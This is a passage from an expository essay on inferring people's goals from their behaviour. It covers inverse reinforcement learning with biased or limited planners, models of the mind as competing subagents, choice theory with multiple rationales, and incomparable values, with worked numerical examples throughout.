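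In another episode she reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. A sophisticated diner would do this to escape temptation. But the longer route also passes the noodle shop, and she may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. The method gives each explanation a probability.

In one case, she ends up at the doughnut shop in two episodes and at the café in a third. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café.

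The diner is imaginary and can't be asked what she wants, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with human onlookers. The 120 people who had already seen the diner go to the café twice gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other people, who saw a single episode without that history and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs or a plain preference more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly. When 50 people saw the three episodes, 54% of their answers (±7 points) favoured the café.

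That is close to 59%, but also compatible with an even split. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the model explains behaviour the way people ordinarily do, and people can be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

### Limits on planning

Noisy rationality can't explain the walker in the maze, because it makes the probability of an action depend on how good the action is, not on how hard it is to find. Jacob and colleagues replace the noise with a planning budget, the number of steps a person searches ahead before she acts. The observer runs the same search, works out what the person would do if she stopped after one step, two steps and so on, and finds the combination of budget and rewards that best predicts her moves. This takes little extra computing, since a search twenty steps deep includes all the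 shallower ones.

In simulated mazes, the method predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a noisily rational model. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so its wrong predictions seem to have come from errors in the inferred rewards.

With human data the advantage nearly disappeared. In chess the method predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best existing alternative. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, it did slightly better than a noise model when Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, and slightly worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty. The inferred budgets were still sensible, with longer searches for stronger chess players, stronger opponents and slower games. But the method assumed that chess players want to win, so the chess results show that one can measure how far people plan, not that doing so helps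 infer what they want.

Imperfect planning may not be a mistake. According to the theory of *resource rationality*, people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention, so the best way to decide is the one that maximises expected reward minus the effort of thinking. Suppose that checking the traffic takes the commuter effort worth 1 and would save her 4 on one morning in five. The expected saving is 0.8, so she is right not to check, even though one morning in five she sits in a jam she could have avoided. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) mentions a study of real route-finding in which people similarly weighed the time a shortcut would save against the effort of planning a different route from their usual one.

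The theory is attractive because it limits which errors an observer can invoke. An observer who can propose a new bias for every odd choice can explain any behaviour. If errors come from the effort of thinking, one assumption about that effort has to explain many choices at once, and it predicts that people will do worse when a problem is harder or the stakes are lower. The theory loses this advantage if the observer can change that assumption for each situation.

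Most recent work follows this approach. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose memories fade but who otherwise act optimally on what they believe, and recovers a simulated person's memory limit from fewer than 100 actions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who choose what to pay attention to, and infers their attentional biases from simulated driving in traffic scenarios taken from real recordings. Two people with different limits often behave identically, so *Identifying Informative Environments* looks for environments in which they would behave differently.

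Chatbot developers face a version of the same problem when the people rating answers have biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* argues that a rater's assumed reliability should depend on the rater's particular response, because trusting everyone less on questions that tend to mislead people would also discount the judgements of raters who weren't misled.

### Learning the planner from data

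Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming it. Behaviour alone isn't enough to do this, because any reward fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. They therefore assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

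They used a neural network that can represent many ways of planning, and tested it on simulated agents moving around small grids. The agents were optimal, impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each kind also had a version with random noise. Each score below is the share of the available reward that someone would collect by acting optimally on the reward a method inferred.

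| Agent observed | Exact planner, assumes agent is optimal | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, assumes agent is near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 96.1% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Short-sighted | 87.5% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Naive hyperbolic, with noise | 47.7% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Noise only | 8.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Average of all twelve kinds | 71.9% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

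The learned planners did better on average, but the exact planner did better for every agent without random noise, even when it wrongly assumed that a biased agent was optimal. The neural network planned only approximately, which did more harm than the wrong assumption about bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, a method needs some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

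When they trained the planner and the reward together without first assuming that the agent is near optimal, the average score fell to 2.6%. An agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward, so even a method meant to learn people's mistakes from data had to start by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

### When mistakes are informative

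Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person's behaviour often reveals more about their goals than a perfectly rational person's does. In their simulations, a driver who plans well ahead merges in the same way whether or not she cares much about speed, so the observer learns nothing about that preference. A driver who plans only a moment ahead swerves off the road to overtake if speed matters enough to her, and otherwise merges. With four equally likely reward functions, watching the most short-sighted driver was about as informative as ruling out two of them, while watching the driver who planned furthest ahead gave almost no information.

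Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in randomly generated environments. Given enough data, every bias they tried except one could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, if it was present to the right degree. (The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses.)

Only an observer with a good model of the bias gets this benefit. An observer who treats a biased person as noisily rational can do worse than if he had ignored her behaviour and kept his initial guess. For example, if a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby, the observer may infer that a distant one isn't much better, when she didn't consider it. But the model doesn't have to be perfect. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed noisy rationality, and so did an observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness.

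All of these results come from simulations. Chan and colleagues explain that an experimenter could not check a reward inferred from a real person's behaviour without already knowing her true reward, and that finding it out would require assumptions about her biases.

### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

Even the right model of a bias may not be enough to infer a person's rewards from their behaviour. In Skalse and Abate's example, a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits, with rewards of −1, −16 and 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so she buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. A completely different set of rewards leads to the same behaviour.

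| | She wants to be fit | She likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | +30 | 0 |

In both columns, buying is worth 1 more to her than staying at home, and exercising is worth 1 less than leaving. Adding noise to her choices doesn't help tell the columns apart, because noisy rationality depends only on these differences. Yet a patient person with the first set of rewards should exercise, for a total reward of 13, while one with the second should buy the membership and never use it. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment. Even an observer with unlimited data who knows exactly how a person discounts generally can't work out what that person would do if they discounted consistently.

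Real models are also slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much error this can cause in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both functions rank all policies identically. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions lead to new states, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a distance the researchers consider very large. Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse, because no bound below the maximum of 1 can be guaranteed for the standard noisy models. But a wrong value for β does no harm by this measure, because it changes only the scale of the rewards.

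A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in predicted behaviour when rewards nearly cancel over time. Suppose a woman with a discount factor of 0.9 can gain 900 now and lose 1,000 at the next step. The discounted loss is also 900, so she is indifferent and accepts half the time. An observer who knows about the loss but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers that she must be gaining 910. This is only about 1% too high, but with her actual discount factor it makes the deal worth 10 to her, and a noisily rational person with β = 1 would accept such a deal almost every time.

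These theorems are consistent with Chan and colleagues' more encouraging findings. Chan and colleagues averaged over the rewards they simulated, whereas Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can guarantee whatever the true reward is. Skalse and Abate suggest that stronger guarantees might be possible if the observer could rule out some rewards beforehand, but the observer would have to be sure that the true reward wasn't among them. The simulations are somewhat reassuring for an observer who wants a decent guess about an ordinary commuter, but someone who plans to have a powerful system optimise hard for an inferred reward should worry more about the worst case.

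Another option is not to model the error at all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward function under which a person's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a stated amount. This works well for Alice. Suppose she loses 0.01 for each day of delay, and the observer assumes that she never falls more than 0.1 short. If the task was worth doing, waiting until day nine left her only 0.08 short. If R were 0.5, doing the task at all would have been a mistake, and she would have fallen 0.58 short. So the observer concludes that R is at least 0.98, without any theory of why she delayed. However, somebody has to choose the 0.1, and too small a number would exclude her true reward.

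### Whether impatience is a mistake

The main objection to this approach is that calling one of a person's desires a bias means taking sides against it. The gym-goer plans at home to exercise later, but wants to go home once she is at the gym. Skalse and Abate note that the best policy is then unclear, since she could stick to her original plan, follow her preference at each moment, or predict her future choices and plan around them. An observer who takes her undiscounted rewards as what she really wants has favoured the preference she has at home over the one she has at the gym. Evans and colleagues also take sides when they conclude that the diner prefers the café, or when they say that a model could predict a reluctant smoker's behaviour well and still miss what she values. Alice, too, might want both to work and to play, as some models of procrastination assume, without either desire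 being an error.

Defenders of this view can reply that many errors involve no second desire. If someone walks to a closed noodle shop, the walk serves none of her goals, and she will turn round if somebody tells her the shop is closed. A chess player who sees a better move in time will play it. In such cases the observer doesn't have to decide which of the person's desires counts, because the person would change her own choice if she knew more or had thought for longer.

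This view explains most of Alice's delay. The naive Alice keeps delaying because she wrongly believes that she will work tomorrow. If she predicted her own behaviour correctly, she would work on day three, with the same reward and the same impatience. Her false belief therefore accounts for six of her eight days of delay. Even on the first day, she would rather finish on day three than on day nine.

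The other two days are harder to call an error, because the sophisticated Alice knows what she is doing and would still rather rest today. The gym-goer's case is even harder, because if she foresees that she won't exercise, she doesn't buy the membership, and no further information would get her to exercise once she was there. An observer who calls her impatience a bias needs some other reason, such as her own wish to be rid of it.

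## The view that a person is several agents with goals of their own

One explanation for such a wish is that a person consists of several agents with goals of their own, and that the wish and the impatience come from different agents. On this view, the gym-goer has a part that cares about her health next year and a part that cares about the next hour, and neither is making a mistake. Even an observer with a perfect model of her errors could not find a single reward function behind her behaviour, because she would not have one.

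Some of the best evidence for the view comes from people who are glad to lose an option. In an essay that Chicago Booth published, the economist Richard Thaler discusses dinner guests who were filling up on cashews before the meal. They were pleased when he took the bowl away, although they could have stopped eating. Someone who consistently maximised one reward function would have no reason to be pleased, because removing an option never improves the best choice available.

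This doesn't prove that each guest was several agents. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, who foresees that she will eat too many cashews, would also be glad to have the cashews taken away.

A more basic reason to expect conflict is that a person has many needs and only one body. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, point out that the brain has to resolve the conflict at some point between noticing an opportunity and acting on it. It could do this early, by combining all rewards into one number and learning from that, or late, after separate parts of the brain have learned from separate rewards and recommended different actions.

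### Planners, doers and competing interests

Thaler and Shefrin (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, proposed "modeling man as an organization". In their model, a person is at any moment both a planner, who cares about the future, and a doer, who cares only about the present. In the 1981 version, they compare the conflict between planner and doer to the one between a firm's owners and managers, and argue that people and firms deal with it in the same ways. For example, a firm might limit what its managers can spend, and a person might put her savings in an account she can't touch until she retires.

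The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awarded Thaler that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains that self-control problems stop people from carrying out their best plans even if they can work out what those plans are, whereas a chess player who overlooks a good move has failed to work out the best plan.

Thaler and Shefrin also apply the model to the effect of pensions on saving, where economists can check its predictions. Suppose a woman saves 300 a month, and her employer then moves 100 of her pay into a pension. If she had already chosen the total that suited her, she should cut her own saving to 200. If she had been struggling to limit her spending, she might go on saving nearly 300 herself, because the doer can't spend the 100 in the pension.

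The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided the person up differently. In Ainslie's account, hyperbolic discounting creates a succession of interests, each of which is strongest when its own reward is close, and they influence each other by a kind of bargaining over time. Suppose that every evening a woman can watch television, which is worth 6 to her at once, or practise the piano, which is worth 10 to her the next day. With the hyperbolic formula and k = 1, practising tonight is worth 10/2 = 5 to her, so she watches television. But she might see tonight as a precedent, so that if she gives in now, she can expect to give in on the next three evenings too. The comparison is then between

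6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 12.50 for television, and

10 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 12.83 for practice.

So she practises, because her idea of what tonight's choice will lead to has changed, though her rewards and her impatience have not. This could explain why people make strict rules for themselves, such as never smoking. If she can persuade herself that this time is an exception, tonight's choice no longer sets a precedent and she goes back to comparing 6 with 5.

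In a 2019 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala describes the mind as a collection of *subagents* that make bids for control. When someone is bored, the habit of looking at their phone makes a bid, and so does their plan to let their mind wander. Each bid inhibits the others until one is strong enough to determine what they do. Bids get more weight when they concern something urgent, such as escaping from danger, or when they come from a subagent whose predictions have been reliable in that situation. Sotala concludes that *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement, "is subagent disagreement about what to do".

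In Sotala's account, some subagents, called protectors, can override the rest to prevent a repeat of something painful. A hypothetical man, Eric, grew up in a home where it was unsafe to disagree, so one protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he promises too much, and he develops a second protector that keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. Eric may like company very much, but an observer who saw only his avoidance might infer that he dislikes it. If he learned that he could safely say no, he might stop avoiding people without any change in how much he likes them.

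Much of this is based on introspection and on a school of psychotherapy called Internal Family Systems. Sotala also draws on a neuroscience model in which the basal ganglia settle conflicts between the brain systems that control movement. He says researchers only partly understand how this works. One reader suggested that subagents might be side effects of simpler goals and beliefs. Sotala found this very plausible, but didn't know how to test which possibility was right.

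### Three ways the parts could produce one act

A list of someone's goals isn't enough to predict what she will do, because the goals could combine in several ways. Suppose a woman has a free evening and two modules, one concerned with a paper she is writing and the other with her friendships.

| Evening | Value for the paper | Value for her friendships | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all evening | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
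| Going to a party | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Writing, then dinner with friends | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

If her brain adds up the modules' values, she writes all evening. If control passes from one module to another, what she does depends on which module is in control. When a friend has just phoned, that may be the module concerned with friendship, in which case she goes to the party.

She has dinner with friends if the modules bargain, at least under a well-known rule from the mathematician John Nash. The rule starts from what each side would get without an agreement, and chooses the option with the largest product of gains over that. Here the alternative might be an evening of dithering, which is worth 0 to both modules. The party and the evening of writing each leave one module with nothing, so their products are zero. (If each module instead had a veto over any change, she might have no ranking between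 some options, which is one way to model incomplete preferences.)

Adding is the closest of these rules to the view that people weigh everything on one scale, and like that view it requires a common unit. If we multiply all the friendship values by three, the party has the highest sum, 18. Bargaining still leads to dinner, and each module still favours the same evening as before when it is in control.

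Bargaining can also look like indifference. If dinner isn't available, the best bargain under Nash's rule is a coin toss between writing and the party, which gives the modules 5 and 3 on average and so the highest product, 15. The odds stay even however much we multiply either module's values, so her behaviour wouldn't show how strongly she felt about either goal, and a log of her evenings would look just like the commuter's log of two roads.

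Adding the values of separate modules can produce different behaviour from learning with one combined reward. For example, an animal might be standing between food on its left and water on its right, and be able to reach only one of them. Its food module values going left at 10 and going right at 0, and its water module does the reverse. Each module calculates its values as if the animal will take that module's preferred action from the next step onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, both modules therefore value standing still for a step at 9. The total for standing still is 18, against 10 for going either way, so the animal never moves. An animal that learned from one combined reward would value standing still at 9 and moving at 10, so it would go to the food or the water.

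### Simulated agents with one module per need

Modules can also help an agent learn. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), a later paper by Dulberg's group, reports simulations of agents that had to keep several bodily variables near target levels. Some agents learned from one combined reward, while others had a separate module for each need. The modular agents explored without any special mechanism for exploration, coped well with changes in their environment, and still did well as the number of needs increased.

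The 2022 paper describes a simple version with four needs. The agent moves around a grid with a different resource in each corner, and it perceives only the squares near it and its four internal levels. Each level starts at 0.5 and has a target of 5. A level falls by 0.004 each step and rises when the agent moves to a square with the matching resource. The agent has one life of 30,000 steps and must learn while its levels fall.

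Each module learns from a reward equal to the drop in the squared distance between its level and the target. Going from 4 short to 3 short earns 7, while going from 1 short to the target earns 1, so a badly neglected need has more influence. At every step, each module assigns a value to each of the four directions. The agent adds up the values for each direction and usually moves in the one with the highest total. The modular and combined learners each had roughly 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues chose settings that suited the combined learner and used the same ones for the modular agent.

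Learning agents usually have to make some random moves early on, or they may settle for the first good place they find. The combined learner did better when it explored randomly for longer. The modular agent matched or beat the best combined learners even when, from almost the beginning, only 1% of its moves were random. Dulberg and colleagues explain that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others. While the agent is heading for food, its water module learns about places it wouldn't have chosen to visit.

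In the second test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the agent's life. Across 50 agents of each kind, the modular ones kept the other three levels stable, whereas the combined learners' levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The formula for the combined reward may explain part of this second result. It takes the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. When the other levels are on target, moving the last one from 1 short to its target earns a reward of 1. But if another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 away from its target, that distance adds 50,625 to the sum, and the same move earns only about 0.002. If the formula simply added the squared distances, the move would still earn 1, so the simulation doesn't show that every agent with a single reward would be so fragile.

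Dulberg and colleagues suggest in their 2023 paper that the advantages of modules may explain why people have long described humans as having multiple selves. Their simulations offer a reason why evolution might have produced modular brains, but they contain no data from people. The results are also compatible with a single scale, because every agent was scored by one number, its total distance from all four targets, and agents with several modules did well on it. Someone who thinks that people have a single overall goal could accept that their brains pursue it through modules.

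### Whether enough goals could explain anything

The main objection to this view is that an observer who can always add another goal can explain any behaviour. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) made this objection precise in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. In their model, an observer knows what a person would choose from every possible menu of options and tries to explain the choices with several *rationales*, each ranking all the options from best to worst. The explanation succeeds if, for every menu, at least one rationale ranks the chosen option above the others on that menu.

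One example is a diner who orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. No single ranking can explain this, because it would have to put chicken above steak and steak above chicken. Two rankings can explain it if the diner uses one when frog's legs are on the menu and the other when they aren't.

Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rationales are enough to explain any choices among N options. There is always some option b that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. When she chooses an option other than b, the ranking with that option first explains her choice. When she chooses b, some other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing option first makes b the best of what is left.

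With four options, there are 20,736 possible patterns of choice across all the menus. Only 24 of these, or one in 864, are consistent with a single ranking, but some set of three rankings can explain any of them. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls the model non-testable.

Even when two rationales fit a person's choices, they may not correspond to two parts of the person. The diner may always want the best meal, and see frog's legs on the menu as a sign that the kitchen can cook a good steak. The menu would then change the diner's beliefs about the steak without changing the goal.

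One answer to the objection is to allow only a few rationales. As the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rationales can explain approaches zero. So if two rationales explained a person's choices among dozens of options, the finding would be informative, because random choices would almost never fit.

But the number of rationales needed to explain a person's choices is a poor measure of how many goals the person has, unless the observer also knows how the goals combine. Kalai and colleagues consider a voter who always picks the median candidate on a scale from left to right whenever the number of candidates is odd. If there are 100 possible candidates, their result implies that it takes more than 40 rationales to explain the voter's choices. They suggest a more natural explanation, which is that the voter has two opposite rationales and tries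 to balance them every time. Their model assumes that one rationale alone determines each choice, so it can require more than 40 rationales to explain a person who has only two goals.

Restricting how the goals combine doesn't rule out much behaviour either, so a theory has to limit the number of goals as well. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, by Ambrus and Rozen, studies models in which a person combines several utility functions in a way that can depend on the menu but must satisfy some simple conditions. If rescaling the functions makes no difference, it generally takes at most five "reasons" to explain each "mistake". An observer could thus explain three mistakes with at most 15 utility functions, which is still a very large number to allow.

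### Limiting the number of goals and who decides

*Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) allows a person only two preferences and studies different rules for deciding which one applies. An *ownership rule* assigns each menu to one of the preferences, and the person then chooses the best option according to that preference. Someone might choose quickly and by instinct from short menus but stop to think when a menu is long.

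Under their *monotone* rule, control can switch from one preference to the other as a menu gets longer, but not back again as it gets longer still. We can see what this excludes by starting with the ordinary standard of consistency, which economists call condition α. Someone who picks an option from a long menu must also pick it from any shorter menu that still includes it. The diner breaks this condition by picking steak from the menu of three and chicken from the menu of two.

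Bhardwaj and LiCalzi relax condition α to *Weak-α*, which allows a person to break condition α at most once along any chain of menus in which each menu contains all the options of the one before. More exactly, if shortening menu A′ to A changes her choice even though her original choice is still available, then shortening any menu B′ within A to a smaller menu B must leave her choice unchanged whenever her choice from B′ is still available. They prove that a person's choices fit the monotone rule if and only if those choices satisfy Weak-α.

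The diner passes this test, since one switch is allowed. But suppose someone picks a from the menu {a, b}, b from {a, b, c}, and a again from {a, b, c, d}. Two preferences could explain these choices if control could switch back and forth. The monotone rule can't explain them, because control would have to return to the first preference as the menu got longer.

Two preferences that take turns cannot explain some behaviour, whatever rule determines which one applies. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's example has five options, which could be flats. Flat 1 is the most pleasant, followed by flat 2 and then flat 3. Flats 4 and 5 are less pleasant but cheap. A woman first strikes off any flat that looks overpriced next to another on her list, then takes the most pleasant one left. Flat 4 makes flat 1 look overpriced, and flat 5 makes both flats 1 and 2 look overpriced.

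| Flats on her list | Flats she strikes off | Flat she takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | None | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 3 |

No single preference could explain two of these choices. If the preference that determined her choice from the second list also determined her choice from the first, she would take flat 2 both times, since it is on both lists and nothing on the first list could rank above it. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs of lists, so explaining her three choices by turn-taking requires three preferences. Yet she has only two concerns, avoiding overpaying and living somewhere pleasant, and she applies both every time, one to shorten the list and the other to choose from it.

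The view can also be made testable if every goal influences every choice. Alcantud and colleagues treat the goals as voters, and assume that an option is acceptable if more than a certain share of them endorse it. The person can find several options acceptable, or none. This model rules out anyone who finds an option acceptable on a long menu but unacceptable on a shorter one, so it can't explain the diner. It rules out exactly the same behaviour whatever share of the votes an option needs, so an observer who knows only which options a person accepts can't tell whether she needs a majority of her goals to agree or just one.

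Some rules do make different predictions if the observer offers the right options. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi study a rule for a person with two preferences, each with a favourite option. She chooses whichever favourite is ranked higher by the other preference, or either one if they tie. They contrast this with *fallback bargaining*, in which she chooses the option whose lower rank across the two preferences is highest.

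The woman with the free evening would behave differently under these two rules. For her paper, writing is best, followed by dinner and then the party, and for her friendships the order is reversed. Under Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's rule, she writes all evening or goes to the party, but never has dinner. Under fallback bargaining, she always has dinner, because it is the only option that neither preference ranks last. Asking her to compare two evenings at a time, as developers do with chatbot answers in RLHF, would not show which rule she follows, because her preferences disagree about every pair and both rules then allow either option.

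Even if the observer has the right rule, the data may not determine the two preferences. Suppose a woman is torn between two good flats and, when neither is available, between two bad ones. Under Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's rule, her choices would not show whether the preference that favours the first good flat also favours the first bad one. With ten such groups of flats, 512 pairs of preferences would fit every choice she could make.

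Finding the smallest set of rationales can also take too much computing. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, prove that the problem is *NP-complete* when the observer has seen choices from an arbitrary collection of menus. It is therefore among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time. The problem is difficult because choices can conflict. If someone took the bus when she could have driven, and on another day drove when she could have taken the bus, no single strict ranking can explain both choices. The observer has to sort all her choices into as few groups as possible so that one ranking can explain each group, and the number of ways to sort them grows very quickly as the choices increase.

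The problem is easier if the observer has seen exactly one choice from every possible menu. But 20 options make more than a million menus, so no real observer will have seen a choice from each. Researchers who apply inverse reinforcement learning to modules, as in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, avoid this search by specifying the modules beforehand.

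## The view that some values cannot be traded at any fixed rate

A person whose modules could each veto any change would lack a ranking between some options. Some philosophers and economists think people often lack such a ranking, whether or not they have modules. A woman choosing between two careers might know all about both and find neither better, without finding them equally good. Other people have a firm ranking but refuse to trade, such as a father who would not put his child at risk for any sum of money. In both cases, the person has no fixed rate for exchanging one value for the other, so an observer who infers one is mistaken.

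### Two careers and a small improvement

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, an example that Andersson and Hsieh (2025) discuss in *Incommensurable Values*. Suppose she finds neither career better. The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that we can't conclude from this that the careers are equally good and that she could toss a coin.

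1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved legal career would then be better than the musical one, which contradicts step 3.
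5. So the original careers are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

The extra $1,000 comes from Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), which compares a career as a lawyer with one as a philosopher. Chang adds that every step of the argument must compare the careers in the same respect, such as how good they are as careers. R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later helped to develop multi-attribute utility.

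Raz also thought that refusing to compare two things can be part of valuing one of them. Many people would be indignant if somebody offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz argued that people who are willing to weigh companionship against money are incapable of companionship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes the lack of a ranking depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

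### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Even people who accept that the woman can't rank the careers disagree about why.

| Explanation | What is true of the two careers |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equally good, but she doesn't know which |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that the legal career is better |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds |
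| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equally good, but they are comparable in a fourth way |

Only the first explanation fits easily with her having a single reward function. If it is right, she is like someone who can't tell which of two boxes is heavier, and more experience of law and music might settle the question.

Chang replies that ignorance can't explain every case. Someone who tastes coffee and tea may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't taste better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

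A second reply doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Suppose that one dollar of salary can never turn a legal career from worse than the musical one into better than it. We start with a legal career that pays so badly that it is worse, and add a dollar at a time until it is better. At some point there must be a legal career that is neither better nor worse than the musical one. If it were exactly as good, then 50 cents more would make it better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would make the difference, which contradicts the supposition.

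This resembles the well-known bad argument that since one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not, nobody is bald. Defenders of the vagueness explanation think "better than" works like "bald". Some salaries make the legal career clearly worse, others make it clearly better, and those in between are borderline cases. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from such vagueness. Vagueness is also the simpler explanation, since everybody already accepts that many words are vague.

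In *Hard Choices*, Chang answers that if it were merely vague which option is better, it would be rational to choose arbitrarily, and hard choices would stop being hard. This seems right about careers but not about coffee and tea, where most people would happily choose at random. So the coffee and tea example, which best rules out ignorance, does little to rule out vagueness, and people choosing careers are usually ignorant of a great deal. Chang tries to avoid both problems with a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, but somebody who has never had a headache for a year might well be wrong about how bad it would be.

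Chang's own explanation is *parity*. Chang argues for it by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. Chang imagines a long series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so they are comparable. If such a small change can't make two comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. This argument also relies on a premise about small steps, which several philosophers have rejected.

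The difference between vagueness, incomparability and parity may not matter much to an observer who only wants to predict choices. All three explanations imply a range of offers, between those the person clearly prefers and those she clearly rejects, where no number represents her preference.

### A range of exchange rates

Economists describe such a person as having *incomplete preferences*, because she violates the completeness axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. In 1962 Robert Aumann proposed a theory that drops this axiom, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok later extended and clarified it. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise it as follows. Instead of one utility function, the person has a set of them, U, and for any two gambles p and q,

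p is at least as good as q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U,

where E[u(p)] is the expected utility of p according to u. If some functions in the set favour p and others favour q, she has no ranking between them. If the set has only one function, this is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose the tenant choosing between rent and commuting time has a range of values for each minute, from 5 to 15 a month, instead of exactly 10. A flat at 900 has a 40-minute commute, and several others have a 30-minute commute. Saving ten minutes is worth 50 a month at the bottom of her range and 150 at the top.

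| Rent of the flat with the shorter commute | Extra rent | Her preference |
|---|---|---|
| 940 | 40 | The shorter commute |
| 980 | 80 | None |
| 1,000 | 100 | None |
| 1,060 | 160 | The lower rent |

She prefers the flat at 980 to the one at 1,000 but can't rank either against the one at 900, as in the small-improvement argument.

Incomplete preferences can also come from uncertain beliefs. In a theory by Truman Bewley, a person has one utility function but a set of probabilities, and prefers an option only if it is better under every probability in the set. Someone who knows how much she minds risk might still be unable to choose between two insurance policies because she doesn't know how likely she is to fall ill.

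She can sometimes rank gambles even when she does not rank their individual outcomes against each other. Andersson and Hsieh describe a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare, which we can restate with flats.

| Coin toss | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 980 with 30 minutes | 900 with 40 minutes |
| Tails | 880 with 40 minutes | 1,000 with 30 minutes |

Both gambles give her the same average commute, but the first has an average rent of 930 instead of 950, so it is better at every value in her range. Hare thinks she should take the first gamble, and Aumann's rule gives the same result. The case is still puzzling because she knows that, whichever way the coin lands, she won't be able to rank the two flats she could get.

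### What a single reward does with a missing ranking

*Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, explains why an observer who treats every missing ranking as a tie reaches a contradiction. If the flats at 980 and 1,000 were each exactly as good as the one at 900, they would be equally good, but she prefers the one at 980.

A noisily rational model can only approximate the tenant's choices. Suppose she chooses at random between flats she cannot rank, and takes the cheaper of two flats with the same commute 95% of the time. The observer sees each pair equally often, sets β to 1 and finds the single reward function that fits best.

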